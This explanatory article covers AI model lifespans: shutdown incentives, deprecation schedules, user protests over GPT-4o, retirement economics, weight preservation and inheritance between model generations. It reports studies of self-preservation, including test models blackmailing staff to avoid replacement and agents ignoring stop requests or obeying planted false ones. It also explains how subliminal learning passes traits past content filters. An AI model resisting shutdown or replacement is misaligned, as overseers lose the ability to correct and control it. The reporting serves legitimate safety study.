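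Both examples limit how far ahead the AI looks, not how long it lasts. The *N*-step agent has no lifespan limit, while a person with a week to live may still write a will. The effect of a fixed lifespan therefore depends on the AI's goal. An AI that has to finish a report by Friday has no reason to care whether it exists on Saturday. One that has to earn as much as possible while it runs has a reason to postpone its end. One that cares about the world after its end has a reason to leave copies or a successor with the same goal.

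A deadline could also lead an AI to attempt something dangerous sooner. Suppose an AI that wants to seize control has a 5% chance of success now and a 40% chance in two years. It does best to wait, unless a one-year limit forces it to act early or not at all. The limit makes success less likely but an early attempt more likely, which is an improvement only if people can survive a failed attempt and learn from it.

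Making an AI short-sighted has drawbacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a crude version could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, an ability many users want. *MONA* (2025) describes the planning horizon as adjustable, with a shorter horizon giving up some performance for safety. It adds that a short-sighted agent could still arrive at a harmful long-term strategy by accident, although this seems very unlikely in practice. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents would give up power more readily, but that an AI might manipulate how time is measured by stopping and restarting its internal clock.

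*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows why a useful agent may resist being shut down. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. It has to be patient to be of much use, so it should prefer finding none today and 101 tomorrow to finding 50 today and none tomorrow. Now suppose it can either find 50 facts today and be switched off tonight, or spend today preventing the shutdown and find 101 tomorrow. It will give up the 50 facts to stay on, and a more patient agent would give up more.

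Thornley's theorem is about a shutdown button, but an agent that can postpone its deadline faces the same choice between giving something up now and running for longer. If the agent can't change the deadline, even a patient one has no reason to give anything up to try. The motive to avoid shutdown therefore matters most when the deadline is easy to tamper with.

Designers might also shape how an AI regards its end. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher suggests giving it a stronger sense of being temporary than humans have, along with enough self-preservation to avoid careless damage. He thinks an AI with good backups would have little to fear from being switched off as long as it trusted people to switch it on again. A final shutdown date would remove that reassurance.

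### An AI that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make it useful, its designers could, for example, lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer access in return for completed tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the skill on people. The goal therefore works as a tripwire, and the AI's lifespan depends on its capabilities rather than a fixed date.

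They also think this goal avoids a problem that affects many harmless-looking ones. An AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep making and checking them, using more and more resources. An AI whose goal has a date is less likely to do this, unless it is unsure what time it is. An AI whose goal is to shut down can't keep going after it succeeds.

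Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an AI with the goal of being shut down would manipulate people into shutting it down. Thornley's results suggest the same, since an agent that prefers to be off will try to cause its own shutdown, sometimes even when it must give something up to do so. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can learn from each early shutdown and make misbehaviour a slower way to get shut down than honest work. For example, they could reduce a misbehaving AI's computing power until it is almost off but can no longer do anything to speed up its shutdown. This reply is reasonable for weak systems, whose tricks people can notice and survive, but less reassuring for an AI that can do serious damage before anyone responds.

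Soares and colleagues preferred an AI that is indifferent to whether someone presses its shutdown button. Indifference would remove the AI's reason to manipulate people, but it requires an exact balance between the AI's ordinary goals and its shutdown goal. Goldstein and Robinson think this balance would be much harder to train.

Copying makes the proposal harder to carry out. An AI that counts only its own running process as itself could switch that process off while its copies keep running. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI that counts every copy and similar version as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they had all stopped. Restarting an AI from a saved file is easy, so one that wants to stay off permanently also has a reason to prevent anyone from doing so.

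A shutdown-seeking AI might also build other AIs to help with its tasks without giving them the same goal. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make its helpers shutdown-seeking too, because it would worry, as human designers do, about helpers that pursue their goals in unwanted ways. But the helpers matter to its goal only while they could interfere with its shutdown, so it has no reason to make sure they stop after it does.

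## How new versions replace old ones, and what happens to the old

Today's commercial language models have no built-in end date. A company replaces a version when it decides to use the machines for something else. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides the process into four stages. An *active* model has full support. A *legacy* model gets no more updates. A *deprecated* model still works, but the company has named a replacement and usually a date for withdrawal. After that date the model is *retired*, and any program that still calls it gets an error. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

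The company also commits to keeping each active model in service until at least a set date, usually a year after release. Nothing happens to the model when that date arrives, so it isn't a built-in limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on October 15, 2026, and stayed in service after Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is only two weeks older.

### How long versions last

The table gives approximate service lives on Anthropic's own platform, but some partners that sell access to Claude models set their own dates. The date in a model's technical name refers to a saved snapshot and may differ from the release date. Opus 3's name contains February 29, 2024, but the model came out in March.

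| Version | Released | Retirement date | Months in service | Days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3 | March 2024 | July 21, 2025 | 17 | 181 |
| Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 | 189 |
| Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 | 60 |
| Sonnet 3.5, first version | June 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 16 | 76 |
| Sonnet 3.5, second version (also called 3.6) | October 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 12 | 76 |
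| Haiku 3.5 | November 2024 | February 19, 2026 | 15 | 62 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 | 114 |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 | 61 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 14 | 60 |

Models from 2024 lasted between 12 and 25 months, and those from 2025 between 12 and 14. The 2025 range excludes Haiku 4.5, which has no end date yet and may extend it. Notice periods have shrunk from about six months to little more than the promised minimum. Haiku 3, the smallest of the three models released in March 2024, lasted longest, probably because it was cheap to run.

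OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It plans to withdraw GPT-5 from its API, the service that lets other companies' programs use its models, on December 11, 2026, 16 months after release. The last GPT-4o snapshots follow on January 14, 2027, about 32 months after GPT-4o first appeared, with three months' notice. Versions that customers have fine-tuned end on the same day as the model they came from. In some cases, a developer may be able to pay for dedicated machines and keep using a model past its shutdown date.

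A version can last much longer in one product than in another. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its release, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The API schedule keeps it available until April 2027.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days and stayed in the product for 641. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it within days after protests. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It added that newer models now let users adjust the tone and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

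That share can still be a lot of people, 100,000 out of every 100 million. It also understates demand if it is a share of all ChatGPT users, because by then only paying customers could select the model.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it as a creative partner called its removal without notice a huge blow to business. Posts about losing the freedom to choose were more likely to use the language of rights, though this is only a correlation.

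Wu's sample is larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style and quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement (a post could count under two reasons). Both samples come from people who used a protest hashtag, so they show why some users objected but not how common the objection was.

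*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment to it a safety concern in itself. If that is right, the strength of a protest is poor evidence of a model's value. The warning applies less to people who had built their work around GPT-4o and had to start again.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before the withdrawal. Moving to the API did not fully solve the problem, because the name GPT-4o covered several sets of weights. The newest fixed snapshot in the API dates from November 2024. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed snapshot of the later version that ChatGPT users knew, and that it closed API access to that version four days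 after the model left ChatGPT. Anyone who moved to the API after that got an earlier version.

### Why companies withdraw working models

Storing a model is cheap, but serving it is expensive. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up 2,000 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. But to answer questions quickly, it would need its weights in the fast memory of AI chips, and at 100 gigabytes per chip, that would take 20 chips. It would need at least that many even if they were idle most of the day, so each request costs more to serve on an unpopular model than on one that spreads the cost over millions of requests.

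Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, and that it retires old ones to make room for new releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, adds that engineers have to keep each old model working with the company's changing systems. Starting a copy only when somebody asks for it would save chips, but it is slow and has its own cost. OpenAI gave its customers different reasons in a *Deprecation notice* for 2026, citing reliability and a simpler choice of models.

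These costs suggest a rule for when to keep an old version:

V > F + c · (K − K′)

V is the monthly value users get from the old version beyond what the successor would give them. F is the fixed cost of maintaining the old version, K is the number of chips it occupies, and K′ is the number of extra chips the successor would need to serve the same users. Each chip would earn c per month in its best other use. The figures below are invented.

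| | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the old version | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Extra value at $6 each (V) | $120,000 | $48,000 |
| Fixed upkeep (F) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Chips displaced (K − K′) | 20 − 4 = 16 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Value of a chip elsewhere (c) | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $88,000 | $90,000 |
| Decision | Keep | Retire |

The weights are identical in both columns. With the later costs, the old version would need 15,000 users to be worth keeping. It could also be worth keeping as a slower service for a smaller group. If the company cut the displaced chips to two and the upkeep to $20,000, the total cost would be $30,000, less than the remaining value.

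V also falls when the successor improves, because V measures only what the old version offers that the successor doesn't. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) similarly assumes, in its model of the industry, that an advance by any competitor lowers the value of a company's existing model. *Wasted large language models* (2026) quotes the researcher Trisovic, who thinks a model's lifecycle depends less on the model than on its competition. It also notes a lack of good data on how long models last and when their use declines, so nobody can test the rule yet.

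A company will not follow this rule exactly, because it counts the money it can collect, not the full value to its users. If a subscriber prefers the old model by $6 a month but would pay the same subscription either way, keeping it brings in no extra revenue. The company may therefore retire a model that its users would collectively be willing to pay for. The work of switching to a new model is a weaker reason to keep the old one than it seems, because keeping it only postpones that work. If switching would cost customers $1 million in total, delaying it by a month at 0.5% monthly interest saves them $5,000.

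### Whether this is designed obsolescence

A company could also shorten a product's life on purpose, so that customers have to buy again. According to *Modern consumerism and the waste problem* (2012), the term "planned obsolescence" comes from a 1932 pamphlet by Bernard London, who proposed penalties for people caught using goods past their expiry date. Manufacturers had already practiced planned obsolescence on a large scale in the Phoebus cartel of 1924, whose members agreed to make light bulbs that burned out sooner.

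The economist Ronald Coase's *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) explains why a seller might want this. A monopolist who sells something durable has to compete with its own later sales. Suppose a machine lasts two years and costs nothing to make, and that Anna would pay $100 for each year's use and Ben $40. If the maker rents the machine, it can charge Anna $100 each year and earn $200. If it sells, it will be tempted in the second year to sell another machine to Ben for $40. Anna can foresee that by waiting she would get a year's use worth $100 for $40, a gain of $60, so she will pay at most $140 in the first year. The maker then earns $180. If the machine breaks after one year, Anna has to pay $100 twice, and the maker earns $200 again.

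Jeremy Bulow developed this into *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986). He concluded that a monopolist with no threat of new competitors will choose inefficiently short product lives. With a few competing sellers, further incentives can lengthen or shorten them. Michael Waldman later studied sellers that make a product obsolete by improving on it. Customers who already own the old version bear the loss when a new one makes it less valuable, so the seller may put too much effort into new versions.

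These theories fit a hosted AI model poorly. Its owner rents it out, so customers hold no old copies that could compete with new sales. When a new version makes the old one less valuable, the owner loses the rent. The owner can also raise the price of an old model, which would be simpler than sabotaging it. A developer that publishes a model's weights is much closer to Coase's seller, because the copies never wear out and users can make more of them. But the developer can't shorten the copies' lifespan and can only release something better.

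The owner of a service can end every customer's use of a model on the same day, a power that the maker of a light bulb lacks. It could use this to push people from a cheap model to a more profitable one, but customers who have to rewrite their software anyway may consider a rival's model. A refusal to keep an old model for customers who offer to cover its full cost, including the cost of the chips it takes from other uses, would distinguish designed obsolescence from a shortage of chips. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity in some cases, which is some evidence against designed obsolescence, but outsiders can't rule it out because the companies don't publish the cost of serving each model.

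### Machines that outlast their models

Replacing a model is harder when it controls a physical machine. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) point out in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* that developers change models and the software around them within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices may stay in use for decades. A hospital robot with a working life of 15 years would go through about 13 models if each lasted 14 months. If testing and certifying each of the 12 replacements took three months, that work would take up three of the 15 years.

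The owner can store and run the model on the robot itself, where no company can withdraw it. The robot then keeps working as it did on its first day, but it misses improvements and security fixes. Computers running old versions of Windows had the same problem when updates stopped, although their hardware still worked. If the robot instead uses a model in a data centre, it gets new versions easily but may stop working when the service ends.

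Morabito and Tatipamula draw on problems with internet-connected household and industrial devices: updates failed, security certificates expired, the online services behind the devices changed, and owners abandoned the devices. They warn that frequent partial upgrades raise maintenance costs and leave a fleet running many different versions, while replacing the hardware to keep up with the models is too expensive to sustain. They propose designing machines so that owners can replace the model, with open standards that let parts from different companies work together. They do not measure how often robots have lost their models, but the retirement dates above make the mismatch in lifespans clear.

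### What happens after retirement

When a model is retired, its owner may keep or delete the weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers need old models for comparison, some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and models might have interests of their own. It called the last reason the most speculative.

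Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it had about future models, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who had grown attached to a model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a guide for those users.

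Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat product and, on request, through the API. In its interview, the model had asked for somewhere to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. It also acknowledges that a model's interview answers can depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the interviewer.

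Other developers seem to do less. *When the Model Retires* (2026) compares the two companies' policies and lists a commitment to preserve weights for Anthropic but only notice periods for OpenAI. Mowshowitz wrote in response to the 2025 announcement that he had seen nothing like it from other AI companies, though a company may keep its old weights without saying so. OpenAI does ease the change for organisations by letting them keep using some older ChatGPT models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

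Some critics think Anthropic takes the models' interests too seriously. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, supports archiving the weights but dismisses the idea that Opus 3 could have morally relevant preferences about being archived. He describes current models as numbers that companies copy and discard a billion times a day. His objection somewhat weakens the case for the interviews, but not the case for preservation, because researchers and users benefit from preservation whether or not the model has interests.

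Others think Anthropic does too little. A writer known as Janus argues that it should keep old models running, or pay a trusted third party to do so, because creating something brings responsibilities. Janus also doubts that an interview by company staff reveals what Sonnet 3.6 would express elsewhere, and another commenter proposed using outside interviewers. Mowshowitz agrees that a wider range of conversations would help, but sees no reason to treat the more emotional answers some users get as the true ones, since those and the interview answers both depend on context. He also notes that Anthropic's promise to keep the weights ends if the company shuts down, and suggests arranging for someone else to take them over.

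Publishing a model's weights would guarantee access to it but give away trade secrets, and nobody could control what people did with the model. Janus asks whether people would want their own brains to be open source.

A more serious objection concerns dangerous models. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom imagines a company discovering after release that its model can help build biological weapons. The company should shut the model down quickly, and keeping the weights might be reckless, because thieves could steal them or an AI system could copy them elsewhere. If that situation is plausible, he argues, Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise. One of his readers suggests keeping such a model on computers with no network connection, where researchers could study it until a fixed date for deletion. This would reduce the danger considerably, but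 somebody would have to guard the file until then. An exception for severe danger would weaken the promise only slightly, since most retired models will never be nearly that dangerous.

Haggstrom also rejects preserving weights as a way to keep a model from misbehaving. If people need a policy to avoid provoking an AI, he says, they should not have deployed that AI. He is right that preservation is a weak safeguard. But he takes the possible welfare of models seriously and accepts that the reasons for keeping weights together make a considerable case.

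### How models act when they face replacement

A company can normally retire a model without its cooperation by no longer sending it requests. The model's conduct matters more when it works as an agent that can send messages, change files or control the machines it runs on. In 2025, Anthropic tested models' conduct in fictional scenarios where a model read a company's emails and learned that somebody planned to replace it, along with a secret about that person. In some cases the model threatened to reveal the secret to prevent the replacement, although it could have accepted the decision.

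The company tested 16 models, and Willison quotes its conclusion that models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that the highest rates were 96% for Claude Opus 4 and 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 80%. Opus 4 had strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival when the scenario offered any, and it objected most to a successor with different values.

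Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of 0% on the test. The company's training experiments suggest that teaching the reasons for good behaviour helped. Examples of a model behaving well in almost the same situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but when the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well and also improved behaviour in other tests.

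That last result matters because a model can learn to pass a particular test without becoming safer elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero on the blackmail test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic concedes that its checks can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by a model acting on its own.

Models don't always resist being replaced. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes tests in which models solved a series of maths problems and some avoided a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing. A team at Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models and told them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. The resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the team explained exactly how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions had caused much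 of it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that such scenarios are artificial, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often similar behaviour occurs in real use.

The newest results concern ordinary stop requests that don't mention a successor. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of software work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. The highest failure rate with this check was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. When the models had no way to check requests on the same tasks, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%.

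However, caution about unverified requests can protect agents from false ones. When the experimenters hid a false stop request in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one. An owner who wants agents to give way to a successor but not to an impostor therefore has to give them a reliable way to tell the two apart.

Some models carried on even after a successful check. They often said that the task took priority or was nearly finished, although their stated reasons may not be the real cause. If unfinished work is the obstacle, the owner can reduce the problem by replacing an agent between tasks or by handing its work to the successor before the switch.

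## What successors inherit, and how long a lineage can stay the same

A company that replaces a model can pass on anything from an exact copy of its weights to a page of notes to its successor. Each method preserves different things and allows different changes.

| Channel | What passes on | What is lost | Where variation enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | Everything the weights contain | Memories stored outside the file | Nowhere, if software checks the copy |
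| Further training of a copy | Most of the old abilities, plus new ones | Whatever the new training overwrites | The new training data |
| Training new weights on the old model's output | Behaviour that shows in the output, including some that nobody intended to pass on | Much of what the old model rarely produces | Random sampling, and what the new network finds easy to learn |
| Written records | Whatever somebody wrote down | Skills that nobody put into words | Editing and interpretation |

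### Exact copies and retrained ones

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) argues that a system that copies itself perfectly can't evolve. Evolution needs differences that offspring inherit, and exact copies have none. If two different models copy themselves exactly, one may outnumber the other, but no third kind will appear.

Selection tends to push the rate of copying errors towards zero, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. In living things, chance and the time and energy that accurate copying takes stop the mutation rate from reaching zero, but software has no such lower limit.

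A successor made by further training a copy of its predecessor can inherit what the predecessor learned, as Model 1-Law inherits almost everything in Model 1. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this kind of inheritance mathematically with selection alone. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long to spread the best behaviour through a population if very few members start with it. Inherited learning removes this delay, because every member can improve the behaviour it inherited.

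Hintze suggests a lineage in which each model copies its weights and then trains the copy on a body of text that it also inherits and varies. He did not test this and knows of nobody who has. Other researchers have built parts of such a lineage, such as models that write their own training data and populations of models whose weights are merged and mutated.

### A model that carries its own description

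Hintze's main experiments used a different method, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. A self-reproducing machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as text to copy into it. In Hintze's version, the description is a computer program, which he calls the genome:

1. A fixed piece of software prompts the model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out its genome.
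2. The software runs the genome, which builds a new network with random weights.
3. The genome trains the new network to write out the same genome.
4. The software prompts the new network, and the cycle repeats.

The software runs every genome in isolation, so an offspring can't copy its parent's file directly. It also picks each character at random according to the model's probabilities, so the model sometimes writes a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

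The simplest genome was 1,791 bytes long and built a network of about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and drew 20 offspring genomes from each model, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. That is about one wrong byte in 5,400, assuming errors occur independently. Every mutation was fatal, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. One offspring, for example, saved its model under a name that the software didn't look for.

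To test whether offspring could inherit mutations, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer copies but never executes. In one offspring, the word "ever" became "evs." All 20 of its children inherited the mistake, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

Hintze then followed three longer lineages. One carried 100 lines, each stating a fact as a question and answer, and its models learned to answer the questions. He chose which offspring continued the lineage by how accurately and efficiently they copied themselves, ignoring their answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed, mostly in the question, and the model answered 84 questions correctly. One question now began "Sporo played at Wimbledon". At that rate, half the lines would have changed after about 690 steps.

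Another lineage carried a short story that nothing ever read. The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. The resources needed to make a copy did affect selection, and they fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

The third lineage carried a set of 64 letters that controlled a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze selected only for success at this task, and the score rose from about 48% to 100% in 107 steps. A procedure in the genome helped by varying only those letters, changing about four of the 64 in each offspring. But even this lineage deteriorated where selection didn't act. An early mutation doubled the resources needed for copying, and a later one left the procedure unable to write three of its twelve possible letters.

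Each lineage was a single run with a tiny model, so the rates would probably differ in other setups. In all three, traits that affected which offspring continued the lineage held steady or improved, and the others drifted.

### When the weights themselves mutate

Training a new network in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly. In this design, the model writes a program that copies its 10,761 weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as its child. The program also contains a controller for the block-catching task, and models with better controllers have more children.

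Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 members at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one weight changed per copy. The controllers handled 50% of the blocks correctly at the start and 57% to 60% on average by the end. None came close to the perfect score that the earlier lineage reached in 107 steps.

Most populations at the highest mutation rate died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them, which biologists call *mutational meltdown*. About 70% of the program was code for copying and 30% was the controller, so a random change was more likely to break the copying than to improve the controller.

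Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate escaped extinction because they stopped mutating. In each of them, a model began to write "#0" in the middle of the line that changed the weights. The programming language ignores anything after a "#", so the program now copied the weights exactly. None of that model's children had fatal mutations, and its descendants took over. Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

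A designer might avoid this dilemma by protecting the copying code from mutation. Without that protection, the populations died out, stopped evolving, or improved a little and then stalled.

### Teaching a new model

A model can also teach its successor by producing text for it to learn from. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 0.6 billion weights. Its makers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes far more computing power than a small research group has. Hintze started a network of the same design from random weights and trained it on up to 2 billion tokens of the parent's output. The child learned to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than the text alone. It also practised writing out the genome.

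The child learned the genome well. After about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes it wrote worked. Its general knowledge was much poorer. Hintze measured this with seven standard tests and a score called *recovery*:

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance)

If guessing scores 25% on a test, a parent scores 65% and a child scores 38%, the child has recovered 13 of the parent's 40 points above guessing, or about a third. The actual child's recovery over the seven tests was roughly that after 2 billion tokens. The curve that best fits the results levels off at a recovery of 0.41, but a straight line fits about as well, so nobody can yet tell how much a longer-trained child would recover.

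The child agreed with its parent most on the kind of text the parent produces without prompting, and it kept more of the facts the parent was most confident about. Making one child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, at $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training 100 better children on 10 billion tokens each would take four and a half years on one such card. He measured only one generation of children, so evidence about losses over several generations has to come from other experiments.

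### What repeated teaching wears away

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data, a decline called *model collapse*. Sampling alone can cause this loss. Suppose a phrase appears in one passage out of 10,000, and each model learns from 10,000 passages written by the one before. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the phrase has a 37% chance of being absent from the first set of passages and an 84% chance of disappearing within ten sets. After that, no later model can learn it from this data.

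In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) followed the loss through ten generations with two models of about 7 billion weights. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those passages, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a check after three generations would have suggested that the language was improving.

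The experimenters also tried keeping only 70% of the passages. Choosing them at random did not preserve the structure, which lasted only when a separate model chose the passages that worked best for answering questions, drawing consistent inferences and writing summaries. Selection preserved the tested abilities here, as it did in Hintze's lineages.

Adding fresh data from people also helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse usually appears within a few generations when there is too little of this data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

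This is plausible for a simple case. Suppose each generation estimates an average from the previous generation's output and adds a random error with a typical size of 1. After 10,000 generations, the typical error is the square root of 10,000, or 100. If 1% of each generation's data is fresh and real, each generation also moves 1% of the way back towards the true average, and the typical error levels off at about 7.

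A model can still be poor even when its error is limited. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes theoretical work in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A little real data can keep a lineage from drifting without limit, but the lineage will still fall short of the quality that real data alone would allow if even a small share of its training data is synthetic.

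### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

A predecessor's output can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with what the output is about. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They told a model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained another copy of the model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the new model named that animal more often than it had before the training.

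Cloud and colleagues thought the teacher and student models probably had to start from the same weights for subliminal learning to occur. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) agrees that the effect occurs mainly in that case, and proposes that the student learns an internal direction that pushes its answers towards the teacher's preference. The signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. In one set of experiments in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per sequence carried about 70% of it.

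Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50% with the add-on size that worked best. When the experimenters removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen in training, the share was only 13%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an add-on.

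Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million weights. They also found it between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design, but it was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model. In that case, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did, and among those students the median increase in preference was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

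How often each number came first in the teacher's lists explained part of the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with random numbers that matched the originals only in that frequency. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. A filter that looks for suspicious words would find nothing in the original lists or the random ones.

The two groups may disagree because they used different methods. Nief and colleagues used larger models that developers had already trained as assistants, while Tang and colleagues used small ones without that training. The strongest transfer between different small models often came after long training that also damaged their language. Neither experiment shows how often serious faults are passed on this way, since both mostly measured the models' favourite animals. They do show that cleaning a flawed model's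 output may not be enough, so a developer who trains a successor on that output has to test the successor itself.

### What written records carry

Written records hold less information than weights, but people can read and correct them. Liu's simulated newcomers did well with a good record. However, a successor can inherit an intact record and be unable to use it. When Hintze trained a model only to copy its genome, it reproduced all 100 facts but couldn't answer any questions about them. He had to train it separately on the answers.

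Even so, an archive of notes has an important advantage over having each model teach the next. Each new version can read the original notes instead of the last version's account of them, so mistakes needn't accumulate.

### How many copying errors a lineage can survive

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for a message to persist among its own mutants. Suppose a message has *L* symbols and each copying gets any one symbol wrong with probability *u*. The chance of an exact copy is (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL) when *u* is small. Let the original message reproduce σ times as fast as its average mutant. It persists only if this advantage makes up for the copies that go wrong:

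σ · e^(−uL) > 1, which means u < ln σ / L

Above this *error threshold*, mutants replace the original even though it reproduces faster. For σ = 2 and a file of 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte, *u* must be below 0.693 / 8,000,000,000, or about 9 errors per 100 billion bits copied. A file ten times as long requires an error rate one-tenth as high.

The formula assumes a very large population and ignores mutations that happen to restore the original. It also treats every symbol as important, whereas many small changes to a neural network's weights make no noticeable difference. If every mutant dies, as in Hintze's shortest lineage, mutants can't take over, and the lineage survives as long as each generation produces at least one good copy.

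Software can remove the limit with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the whole file. The computer recalculates it from the copy and rejects the copy if the two numbers differ. With a good 256-bit checksum, the chance that a damaged file passes by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

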